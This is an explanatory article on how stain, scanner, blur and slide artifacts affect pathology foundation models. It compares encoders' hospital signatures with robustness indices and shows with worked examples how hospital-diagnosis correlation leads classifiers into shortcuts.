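# Stain variation, focus blur and slide artifacts in multimodal pathology models

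## How does tissue become an image that a model can read?

Computational pathology uses software to analyze images of tissue, most often to detect, classify or grade cancer. For more than a century, pathologists have examined thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan those slides. Each scan produces a whole-slide image, a very large file that a pathologist can read on a monitor and a model can analyze.

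These images vary for reasons unrelated to disease. Laboratories stain tissue more or less strongly, and scanners from different makers render the same slide in different colors. Slides also carry dust, bubbles and folds, and parts of a scan may be blurred. Most of this variation enters at an identifiable step between the patient and the file, so it helps to follow a biopsy through a real laboratory. Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) describe a large private laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, in *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*. They examine all 544 biopsy slides that the laboratory scanned on a single day in 2025.

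### From biopsy to glass slide

Staff in Coimbra first put the biopsy into a formaldehyde solution. This step, called fixation, stops the cells from digesting themselves and keeps the tissue's structure close to what it was in the body. Uneven fixation can change how the tissue later takes up dye. Tissue can also be damaged before fixation. A surgeon who removes it with a heated wire loop burns its edges, and the burns stay visible on the slide. After fixation, a machine works overnight to replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, which makes it firm enough to cut.

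A technician then cuts the wax block into sections, 3 µm (thousandths of a millimeter) thick in Coimbra. Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, give the usual thickness as 3 to 4 µm in Japan and 4 to 5 µm in the United States, but note that these are targets, not measurements. When they compared sections of different thickness that had gone through the same staining machine together, the thicker ones were darker, with less distinct detail. A section of a large piece of tissue often varies in thickness, especially if it was cut by hand. A section can also fold over, which stacks layers of tissue.

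Unstained sections are nearly transparent, so they are usually stained with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colors most other tissue pink. Sections absorb more dye the longer they are stained. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) measured this with a dye-absorbing film on glass slides and found that absorption rose linearly with staining time between 15 seconds and 6 minutes. They also ran the film through three staining machines of the same model, in one clinical laboratory, on identical protocols. Over five days, the standard deviation within each machine was 23 to 30% of the mean.

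That figure probably overstates the effect on tissue. The film's colors scattered about three times as widely as those of liver tissue on the same slides, and only one of the three machines showed a statistically significant change over the five days. Staining of tissue does still vary from day to day. Inoue and Yagi cite Gray and colleagues, who found that the balance between the two dyes in tissue differed by an average of 0.47% between slides stained on the same day and 8.32% between slides stained on different days.

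Staining can vary more between laboratories. Pre-diluted dye solutions degrade with storage time and temperature, and pathologists disagree about how much of each dye looks right, as *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* notes. To capture this variation, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent samples of colon, kidney and skin to 66 laboratories for routine H&E staining (*Staining normalization in histopathology*). Staining can also vary widely within a single dataset. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* reports a more than fivefold range of hematoxylin intensity across the slides in SurGen. Old slides also fade, so researchers who build datasets from an archive have to check for fading.

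Finally, a machine uses a mounting medium to fix a coverslip, a thin sheet of glass, over the tissue. Dust and air can get trapped underneath. Small bubbles rarely trouble a pathologist at a microscope, but they make the slide's surface uneven, and according to *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology*, the scan then usually shows areas of tissue out of focus. Pathologists also draw on the glass while they work, so slides scanned after diagnosis can have pen marks. Coimbra scans its slides before a pathologist receives them, and none of the 544 slides had pen marks.

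### Why a scanner misses focus

A slide scanner is a motorized microscope with a camera. At its usual highest setting, 40x, each pixel covers about 0.25 µm of tissue. The scanner photographs the slide in small squares or long strips, and software stitches them into one image.

A high-magnification lens has a shallow depth of field, so only a very thin layer at a certain distance from the lens appears sharp. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence with clinical-grade performance* that uneven tissue easily falls outside that layer. Refocusing at every position would solve the problem but take far too long.

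In *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging*, Moles Lopez, D'Andrea and colleagues (2013) describe how their laboratory balances focus accuracy against scanning time. The scanner takes a quick low-resolution picture to find the tissue and divides it into regions of at most 100 mm². It focuses at nine points in each region and uses them to estimate the height of the tissue everywhere else. Each point takes 2.8 seconds. A large slide of about 443 mm² needs at least five regions, so focusing takes about two minutes of a total scanning time of roughly six. Doubling the number of points would add about two minutes. With nine points per region, about 75% of more than 2,500 slides scanned properly.

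A fold disrupts this procedure because folded tissue is thicker than its surroundings and comes into focus at a different lens position. If the scanner places a focus point on the fold, that position enters the estimate for the region, and flat tissue nearby can be out of focus. The fold also hides the tissue beneath it. In *Deep Features for Tissue-Fold Detection in Histopathology Images*, Babaie and Tizhoosh (2019) proposed detecting folds in the quick first picture so that the scanner could place its focus points elsewhere.

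Scanners also have difficulty focusing on tissue without much texture, because they find focus by measuring sharpness and uniform tissue has few edges to measure. Thick sections can cause focus errors as well. Yagi and Gilbertson (2008) compared sections of 2 to 9 µm in *A relationship between slide quality and image quality in whole slide imaging* and found that cartilage was sharp at 2 µm but had out-of-focus areas at 9 µm. On a thin, even section, six hand-placed focus points gave images as good as the 36 to 40 that the scanners chose automatically, which suggests that flat tissue can matter more than a large number of points. Scanning at several depths, known as z-stacking, can largely remove the errors caused by uneven tissue, according to *Whole Slide Images in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Digital Pathology*, though the scanner must then record each area more than once.

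Scanners have improved since 2013. The Coimbra machine averaged 48 seconds per biopsy slide, and an earlier validation there found that fewer than 0.6% of scans needed repeating. But a scan that isn't repeated may still contain blur. Small out-of-focus areas show only at high magnification, and *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* reports that pathologists usually find them while reading the case. A model that runs before the pathologist therefore receives scans that haven't had this check.

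The scanner also affects how the image looks. Each manufacturer uses its own proprietary color calibration, and even two scanner models from the same company can produce different colors. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* gives an example in which the same slides looked pinkish from an Aperio scanner and more purple from a Hamamatsu. Stitching can leave misaligned joins or stripes, and dirt on the camera lens produces evenly spaced stripes down the image.

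### From file to tiles

The file then needs compressing, and some formats save space by permanently discarding detail. *Deep Learning Models for Digital Pathology* (BenTaieb and Hamarneh, 2019) gives the common size of a whole-slide image as 200 megabytes to 10 gigabytes. Most files store the slide as a pyramid, with the same tissue at several resolutions. Inoue and Yagi also list viewing software and monitors among the causes of color variation, but those affect only human readers, since a model works directly on the stored pixel values.

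At 40x, an image can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, too many for a graphics processor to take in at once. Software therefore cuts it into small squares called tiles, often 224 by 224 pixels. An image filled with tissue would produce nearly 200,000 tiles, each covering a square of tissue less than 0.06 mm wide. A blurred patch half a millimeter on a side is small on the slide, but it fills more than 70 tiles, which may contain no sharp tissue at all.

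### Whole-slide variation and local defects

Pathologists have no agreed classification of artifacts, the defects that preparation and scanning leave behind. Some authors group them by whether they originate in the tissue, the slide or the scanner. Grouping them by how much of the slide they affect is more useful for understanding models. Variation in stain and scanner color changes the appearance of the whole slide but leaves the structures in place. A fold, a bubble or a pen mark hides or distorts tissue only in one spot. The two groups overlap somewhat, because a thick section is darker throughout and also harder to focus.

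Borrecho and colleagues ran GrandQC, an open-source network that marks artifacts pixel by pixel, on their 544 slides. The results give an idea of how common local defects are.

| Type of artifact | Slides with any detection | Mean share of tissue area | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark spots | 94.5% | 1.89% | Debris on the section, the coverslip or the scanner's light path |
| Out-of-focus areas | 40.4% | 1.18% | Scanner focusing; interference from the mounting medium |
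| Folds | 59.2% | 0.84% | Sectioning |
| "Pen marks" | 83.5% | 0.48% | In this sample, burnt tissue edges and surgical ink |
| Air bubbles and slide edges | 59.0% | 0.30% | Coverslipping |

A slide counts in the second column if it has even one pixel of artifact, so those percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Artifacts covered 1.46% of the tissue on the median slide, but more than a tenth of it on 12.3% of slides. A manual check confirmed that no slide had pen on it, so every detection in the pen-mark row was false. The study made no comparable check of the other rows, which are best read as what GrandQC flagged and not as confirmed defects. The type of artifact also doesn't show what caused it, so a person still has to look at a blurred region to decide whether to scan the slide again or prepare a new one.

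### Three kinds of system

Most research on these problems concerns encoders. An encoder is a network that turns a tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get nearby embeddings. Two current examples, UNI and Virchow2, are pathology foundation models, which developers pretrain on very many images so that others can reuse them for many tasks. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the pretraining data as more than 100 million tiles from 100,426 slides for UNI and 3.1 million slides for Virchow2.

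Both encoders learned by self-distillation, without diagnostic labels. The training procedure makes two altered views of a tile, with different crops or colors, and feeds them to two versions of the network. It then adjusts one version, the student, so that its output matches that of the other, more stable version, the teacher. This favors embeddings that stay the same when colors change. But the network only learns to handle the color changes that the procedure generates, and a real scanner may produce others.

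To get a diagnosis from an embedding, a developer trains a small classifier on labeled examples. The simplest kind computes a score, *w · z + b*, where *z* is the embedding and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted in training. A positive score might mean tumor and a negative one normal tissue. If a different scanner moves the embedding from *z* to *z + d*, the score changes by *w · d*. Even a large shift leaves the score unchanged if it is at right angles to *w*, so a shift in embeddings doesn't by itself show that diagnoses will change. But a small shift along *w* can flip the answer for a tile that was already near the boundary.

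To classify a whole slide, another network combines the embeddings of the slide's tiles, often giving each a weight. The weights depend on the embeddings, so a defect in a tile can change both its embedding and its weight.

Image-text matching models use a second encoder for text and place images and descriptions in the same embedding space. PLIP was trained on 208,414 image-text pairs from medical Twitter and other public sources. CONCH was trained on 1.17 million pairs, and KEEP adds a structured database of diseases. To classify a tile, the user writes one description per diagnosis, and the model selects the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. If the pixels change, the image's embedding moves while the descriptions' embeddings stay fixed, so a different description may become the closest. The boundary between two diagnoses depends on how the user worded the descriptions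 and has not been fitted to labeled slides for the task.

A pathology assistant takes an image and a question and generates a text answer. PathAsst combines an encoder called PathCLIP with the language model Vicuna-13B. CPath-Omni, which has 15 billion parameters, passes the output of Virchow2 and a second image encoder to Qwen2.5-14B. If stain variation, blur or an artifact alters the pixels, the language model receives altered embeddings from the encoder. It also receives the unchanged question, which may contain strong hints, so the assistant can produce a plausible answer that depends little on the image. CPath-Omni may inherit some of Virchow2's sensitivities, but the language model could amplify or mask them, so results for an encoder do not automatically transfer to an assistant built on it.

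### What robustness means

A model is robust here if its output stays the same, or close to it, when an image changes in a way that carries no information about the patient, such as when the slide is rescanned on another machine. In symbols, *f(T(x))* ≈ *f(x)*, where *x* is the image, *f* is the model and *T* is the change.

A model that calls every slide benign is completely insensitive to stain variation, blur and artifacts, so insensitivity alone is not enough. A model must also detect changes that matter, and these can look much like the ones it should ignore. Nuclei may be dark because the section spent a long time in hematoxylin, or because they belong to tumor cells with extra DNA. A model that ignored darkness altogether would avoid errors from the staining difference but miss some signs of disease.

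Blur is the clearest case because it removes detail that later processing cannot reliably restore. How much this matters depends on the question. The standard grading system for invasive breast cancer includes a count of dividing cells, which is impossible to make if the nuclei have blurred together, but the arrangement of the glands may still be visible in the same image. A robust model should give the same answer about the glands as it would on a sharp image, but report much lower confidence in the count. Where a fold hides the tissue completely, the model should give no diagnosis or flag the slide for a new scan. A test that only counts unchanged predictions would score it as a success if the model repeated its earlier answer when the tissue was no longer visible.

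## Do pathology encoders record which hospital a slide came from?

Slides from one hospital share a staining protocol, a scanner and often a type of patient. An encoder that detects these similarities may place the slides' embeddings close together even when the tissue differs. Researchers call the information about the hospital in these embeddings a center signature.

Researchers use two tests for hospital information in embeddings. They train a classifier to predict the hospital from an embedding, or they check whether a tile's nearest neighbors, the tiles with the most similar embeddings, come from the same hospital. The evidence below covers encoders, including the image encoders of a few models trained on text, but not pathology assistants.

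### Naming the hospital from an embedding

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (January 2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten public encoders on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumor slides from many medical centers. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centers, so that each cancer came from several centers and each center supplied several cancers. For every available combination, they drew 10 slides at random and kept 10 tiles per slide, which gave 2,000 tiles. They inspected the tiles and discarded blank or abnormal ones, so conspicuous artifacts are unlikely to explain their results.

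They then fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to each encoder's embeddings. It identified the correct center for 93.2 to 99.3% of tiles, depending on the encoder, compared with about 20% for guessing. The same method was less accurate at identifying the cancer. With embeddings from EXAONEPath, it got the center right for 98.7% of tiles and the cancer for 80.8%. That gap doesn't prove that encoders capture the hospital better than the disease, because some tiles don't contain enough tissue structure to show which organ they came from. With embeddings from an eleventh encoder, which its developers had trained on a single tissue with robustness in mind, the method identified the center for only 69.2% of tiles.

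Several of the same researchers later tested 20 encoders in a larger study, PathoROB. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-led the study, reports that linear classifiers identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, averaged over three datasets.

Predicting the hospital from a tile's nearest neighbors gives more varied results. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) assigned each tile to the most common hospital among its nearest neighbors. This was right 91 to 100% of the time on lymph node tiles from two hospitals, but only 48 to 79% of the time on TCGA tiles from four centers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A linear classifier can use a weak hospital signal in one direction of the embedding, whereas a neighbor vote works only if the hospital has a large effect on which tiles count as similar overall.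 The robustness indices are meant to measure that effect.

### Two measures with the same name

De Jong and colleagues found the 50 nearest neighbors of every tile. They counted the neighbors that showed the same cancer as the tile, added up over all tiles, and divided by the number that came from the same center:

*R* = (neighbors of the same class) / (neighbors from the same center)

They called this ratio the robustness index. A value of 1 means class and center influence the neighborhoods equally. On their tiles, an encoder that sorted images perfectly, but only by center, would score about 1/4, because each center supplied about four cancer types and a quarter of the neighbors would have the same type by chance. An encoder that sorted perfectly, but only by cancer type, would score about 4.

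Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine encoders, a tile's neighbors were more likely to come from the same center than to show the same cancer. Among these nine, Virchow and UNI2-h, the successor to UNI, both scored 0.93, UNI scored 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

Neighbors that share both class and center count above and below the line in this ratio. They pull it toward 1, yet they carry no information about which of the two brought them close. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) leave them out of the index they introduced with PathoROB, in the preprint *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. As Grisi and colleagues restate it, the PathoROB index uses only two counts:

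*RI* = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* is the number of neighbors with the same class but a different center, and *OS* is the number with a different class but the same center. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is neutral.

Suppose a tile has 50 neighbors, divided as follows:

| | Same center | Other center |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class** | 25 | 5 |
| **Other class** | 15 | 5 |

Thirty neighbors share the class and 40 share the center, so de Jong's ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. Five share only the class (*SO*) and 15 share only the center (*OS*), so the PathoROB index is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Both values show that the center dominates. The two measures always give the same result on this point when computed from the same neighbors, because the ratio exceeds 1 and the index exceeds 0.5 exactly when *SO* exceeds *OS*. But their scales differ, so 0.75 looks like a mild problem on de Jong's ratio and would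 be a good score on the PathoROB index.

De Jong's ratio can also change even if the balance between neighbors that share only the class and neighbors that share only the center stays the same. If 40 neighbors shared both class and center, 2 only the class, 6 only the center and 2 neither, the ratio would rise to 42/46 = 0.91, while the PathoROB index would stay at 0.25.

Both measures have the same name, so readers have to check the formula before comparing numbers. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for instance, uses de Jong's ratio with 25 neighbors instead of 50. For each encoder, PathoROB finds the neighborhood size at which a vote among neighbors best predicts the biology, then applies the median of those sizes to all encoders.

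### How the encoders rank

PathoROB contains about 100,000 tiles, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. They form four datasets:

- Camelyon has tumor and normal lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals.
- Tolkach ESCA has six types of esophageal tissue from three sources.
- TCGA 4×4 has four cancers from four centers.
- TCGA 2×2 has 94 small groups, each of which crosses two cancers with two centers.

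Within a dataset, or within one of the small groups, every combination of class and hospital has the same number of tiles. Knowing the hospital therefore doesn't help predict the diagnosis, and an encoder can't appear robust just because one hospital supplied most of the tumors.

The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, reports deficits in all 20 encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the preprint's scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range from a separate calculation for ten encoders, from 0.469 for Phikon-v2 to 0.886 for the newer GenBio-PathFM.

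Grisi and colleagues also ran PathoROB's data through 20 encoders they chose. The table shows the PathoROB index for 15 of them on three datasets, with the unweighted average in the last column. An asterisk marks encoders whose training included text.

| Encoder | Training slides | Parameters | Camelyon | TCGA 4×4 | Tolkach ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 1.13 billion | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
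| CONCHv1.5* | 100,000 | 307 million | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 632 million | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| CONCH* | 21,400 | 86 million | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| H0-mini | 6,093 | 86 million | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 632 million | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 681 million | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
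| MUSK* | 33,000 | 307 million | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 307 million | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Hibou-B | over 1 million | 86 million | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 86 million | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 307 million | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 307 million | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

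For encoders that Filiot and colleagues also tested on Camelyon, their values were within 0.05 of those here, so the index seems reproducible. But it depends heavily on the dataset. UNI, for example, scores 0.88 on esophageal tissue and 0.11 on Camelyon. Of the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, 11 scored below the neutral 0.5 on Camelyon, one did on TCGA 4×4 and none did on Tolkach ESCA. An encoder's robustness index therefore means little without the tissue and hospitals used to measure it.

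Results can differ even within TCGA. UNI fell on the center-dominated side in de Jong's test (0.88, where 1 is neutral) and on the biology-dominated side in TCGA 4×4 (0.67, where 0.5 is neutral). The difference must come from the data or the neighborhoods, because both formulas would put UNI on the same side if these were the same. De Jong and colleagues used different cancers from Grisi and colleagues, and 50 neighbors instead of 71, but no one has shown which difference matters.

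Camelyon may be the hardest dataset because its two hospitals' slides look so different. Tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Radboud. The two hospitals also used scanners from different manufacturers, so differences between hospitals in this dataset are also differences between scanners.

Filiot and colleagues examined Phikon-v2 embeddings of a wider set of Camelyon tiles, from five Dutch hospitals. They used software to group the tiles without labels, then scored how well the groups matched the true labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for the presence of cancer. The embeddings from three hospitals that shared a scanner model merged into a single cloud, while the other two hospitals, each with its own scanner model, formed separate clouds. For Phikon-v2, at least, much of what looks like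 a hospital signature may come from the scanner. Five hospitals with three scanner models are too few to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the staining.

Midnight-12k leads on TCGA 4×4 by a wide margin, but its developers trained it only on TCGA, so the benchmark overlaps with its training data. To test whether this overlap explained the lead, Grisi and colleagues compared esophageal tiles from TCGA with esophageal tiles from elsewhere. Midnight-12k gained more from the TCGA tiles than any other encoder did, but it still led without them. Phikon, also trained only on TCGA, had no comparable advantage. Grisi and colleagues concluded that the overlap increases Midnight-12k's lead but doesn't create it.

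The table also omits a family of encoders released in January 2026 by Aignostics, a company that helped build PathoROB. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents them as the most robust available, but that is the developers' own claim, and neither Filiot's nor Grisi's comparison includes them.

### Do size, data or text predict robustness?

According to BIFOLD's summary of PathoROB, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the preprint found a correlation of 0.692 between training-set size and robustness.

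The encoders in Grisi's comparison support this less clearly. The paper doesn't report rank correlations, but they can be calculated from its tables. Across all 20 encoders, the average index has a rank correlation of only about 0.24 with the number of training slides and about 0.43 with the number of parameters, where 1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

Some of the exceptions had unusual training. Three of the 20 encoders learned from text, and three learned by distillation, or copying the output of other encoders. H0-mini, for example, was distilled from the much larger H-optimus-0 but scores higher on Camelyon (0.74 against 0.66). Without those six, the correlation rises to about 0.5 for training slides and 0.8 for parameters. These figures are suggestive at best, because they rest on only 14 encoders, several from the same developers.

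Comparing successive versions of the same encoder avoids some of this. Virchow2 has the same architecture as Virchow but trained on twice as many slides, and it scores higher on all three datasets. UNI2-h also improves on UNI. Phikon-v2, however, has more than three times the parameters of Phikon and trained on nearly ten times as many slides, yet it scores no better overall and worse by de Jong's ratio. Hibou-L and Hibou-B both trained on more than a million slides, but Hibou-L is larger and has the lower average. Scale seems to help on the whole, but not reliably, and the training recipe often changes along with it. Grisi and colleagues cite Virchow2 as a model trained with image alterations adapted to pathology.

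The best evidence that training on text helps comes from CONCHv1.5, which started from UNI's image encoder and was trained further on 1.26 million pairs of images and captions. It scores higher than UNI on Camelyon (0.77 against 0.11), TCGA 4×4 (0.83 against 0.67) and Tolkach ESCA (0.95 against 0.88). One plausible reason is that captions describe tissue and rarely mention the scanner, so knowing the hospital doesn't help match an image with its caption. But the further training also added new images from research articles and educational material, which may account for part of the gain.

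MUSK was also trained on images and text, but it scores 0.37 on Camelyon, below several vision-only encoders, so text training alone isn't enough for a high score. Averaged over the three datasets, CONCHv1.5 and CONCH rank second and fourth of the 20 encoders, and MUSK ranks twelfth. These studies can't isolate the effect of text because they include only three text-trained encoders, and the encoders differ in many other ways. They also measured only the image embeddings, so they don't show whether a text-trained model that scores well also gives steadier answers when it matches a tile to written diagnoses.

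Grisi and colleagues included one encoder, DINOv2-B, that was trained on ordinary photographs and never on pathology images. Its index on Camelyon was 0.56, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. But it also had the lowest accuracy of all the encoders at telling tumor from normal tissue, at 91.9%. An encoder can have a high index even if it distinguishes tissue poorly, so developers need to read the index alongside accuracy.

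### Tiles that the average hides

The PathoROB index gives one number per encoder and dataset, but Grisi and colleagues point out that this number can depend on a small fraction of the tiles. A tile affects the index only if its neighborhood contains at least one *SO* or *OS* neighbor. On Camelyon, where the procedure selected a neighborhood of 11, 86 to 93% of neighbors shared both class and hospital with the tile. The first *SO* or *OS* neighbor typically appeared at about rank 149. Only 10 to 46% of tiles affected the score, depending on the encoder, and these tiles differed between encoders.

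Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, searches outward from each tile until it has found the five nearest neighbors of each informative kind. It then compares their average distances:

margin = (*d*<sub>OS</sub> − *d*<sub>SO</sub>) / (*d*<sub>OS</sub> + *d*<sub>SO</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>SO</sub> is the average distance to tiles of the same class from another hospital, and *d*<sub>OS</sub> is the average distance to tiles of another class from the same hospital. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when matching tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital, and negative when it is farther away. Each tile has its own margin, so one can examine the spread of the margins as well as the typical value.

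| Encoder, on Camelyon | Median margin | Tiles at or below zero | Average margin of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

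Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but CONCH had nearly twice as many tiles at or below zero. Midnight-12k had a better median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse tail. On all three datasets, each of the 20 encoders had a negative average across its worst tenth of tiles. On Tolkach ESCA, GenBio-PathFM had only 3.8% of tiles at or below zero, yet its worst tenth averaged −0.02. An encoder with a good average can still represent some tiles mainly by their hospital.

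The margin adds little to the PathoROB index for ranking encoders. Their rankings on Camelyon correlate at 0.95, even though the index uses only a small share of the tiles. Unlike the index, the margin can identify the vulnerable tiles. These might share a tumor subtype or a kind of patient, but Grisi and colleagues haven't yet shown what they have in common. The margin also needs labels for whatever it tests, so it can't reveal unrecorded technical differences.

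They also applied it to four slide-level encoders, which combine the tiles of a slide into one embedding. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centers, a vote among neighbors identified the center correctly 98.7 to 100% of the time, so combining tiles did not remove the information about the hospital. Only one encoder, PRISM, had a positive median margin (0.26), and 28.8% of its slides had margins at or below zero.

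### Does a recoverable hospital affect predictions?

None of this by itself shows that a diagnosis would change, because shifting an embedding at right angles to a linear classifier's weights doesn't change its output. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue, and the second is 0 for hospital A and 3 for hospital B. The straight-line distance from a tumor tile at A is 1 to normal tissue at A and 3 to a tumor at B. Its margin is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5, which is negative because the tile is closer to the other tissue type at its own hospital than to the same tissue type at the other hospital. A linear classifier that uses only the first number still gets every tile right. Predictions can therefore be correct even when the hospital is recoverable from the embedding and the robustness score is poor.

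Real encoders come close to this. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2 has an index of 0.02, but a vote among neighboring tiles still separates tumor from normal tissue with 95.4% accuracy, because the closest tiles usually share both the hospital and the class. With Virchow2, the hospital is recoverable but does not dominate. The index is 0.81, yet the same kind of vote correctly identifies the hospital for 95.7% of tiles.

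Ebbert and Della Corte's results also support the objection. They tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from one hospital and measured how easily a classifier could tell which slide a tile came from. The classifier did best with HistoEncoder, which its developers had trained on prostate tissue, at 90.3%. HistoEncoder was also the best at recognizing cancer patterns on a slide left out of training, with 59.7% accuracy compared with 47 to 52% for the others. An encoder can evidently record a tile's origin strongly and still transfer well. However, nine slides is a small sample, and the study examined differences between slides, not between hospitals.

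De Jong and colleagues doubt that hospital and biology separate so neatly. Hospitals treat different patients, so medically relevant properties tend to correlate with the hospital, and the directions that encode the two are unlikely to be at exact right angles. They also found that logistic regression was more often wrong on the tiles that a vote among neighbors had misclassified because of look-alikes from the same center. This is consistent with a hospital effect on linear classifiers but doesn't prove one, because a tile with little diagnostic tissue would be hard for both methods.

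Grisi and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings while gradually strengthening the link between diagnosis and hospital in the training data, from none to perfect. The training set stayed the same size, with the same total number of tiles from each class and from each hospital. They then tested the classifiers on balanced tiles from the same hospitals. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets. The correlations were weaker on tiles from hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, as one would expect since these tiles also differ in other ways.

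A classifier's ability to identify the hospital doesn't by itself show that diagnosis will suffer. But a dominant center signature made classifiers more vulnerable when the training data linked hospital and diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues measured each performance loss relative to training data with no such link, so their experiment doesn't show whether the signature also reduces accuracy in balanced data. Developers can gauge this risk by checking how strongly hospital and diagnosis are correlated in their training slides.

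## When does the hospital signature cause a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital signature can cause wrong diagnoses if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. A classifier can then reduce its training error by recognizing the hospital, but it makes mistakes on patients who don't fit the correlation. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. All the evidence below comes from encoders and the classifiers built on them, not from pathology assistants.

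### How a classifier learns the hospital

Suppose hospital A is a cancer center and hospital B mostly does screening. Each supplies 100 tiles for training:

| | Tumor tiles | Normal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 90 | 10 |
| **Hospital B** | 10 | 90 |

The rule "A means tumor, B means normal" is right for 180 of the 200 tiles, or 90%. Suppose also that the tissue's appearance indicates the right answer for 80% of tiles, at both hospitals and for both classes. Then 8 of B's 10 tumor tiles look like tumor, but so do 18 of its 90 normal tiles. Only 8 of these 26 tiles are tumor, so a classifier makes the fewest training errors by calling all 26 normal. The numbers are reversed at A, so the classifier with the fewest training errors overall ignores the tissue and uses only the hospital.

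If each hospital later sends equal numbers of tumor and normal tiles, this classifier will be right only half the time, while one that relied on the tissue would still be right 80% of the time. If the pairing reverses, so that B sends the tumors, the signature-based classifier's accuracy falls to 10%.

Even if the link between hospital and diagnosis never changes, some patients get a wrong answer because the classifier misses all ten tumors from hospital B. Its overall accuracy of 90% doesn't reveal this, and neither would a test on held-out tiles from the same collection, which have the same link. To find the problem, a developer has to measure accuracy separately for each class at each hospital, or test on data without the link.

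In practice, the effect is usually partial, because the tissue evidence is stronger in some tiles than in others. In this example, the odds are 9 to 1 against tumor for a tile from B. The classifier will still label the tile as tumor if the tissue evidence outweighs those odds, so it detects obvious tumors but misses ambiguous ones. The effect also depends on the encoder. If the hospital shifts embeddings much further than a tumor does, a classifier can rely on the hospital signature with small weights, which most training procedures favor.

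The experiments below measure the strength of the link with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (hospital and diagnosis are unrelated) to 1 (one fully determines the other):

*V* = √( *χ*² / (*M* × *m*) )

*M* is the number of images, *χ*² measures how far the counts in the table depart from those expected if hospital and class were unrelated, and *m* is the smaller of the number of classes minus one and the number of hospitals minus one. For the table above, *V* is 0.8. When both hospitals are the same size and both classes are equally common, as here, *V* is the difference between the hospitals' tumor shares (90% − 10%). At *V* = 1, hospital and tissue predict the label equally well in training, so nothing in the data favors relying on the tissue over the hospital.

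### Why The Cancer Genome Atlas invites shortcuts

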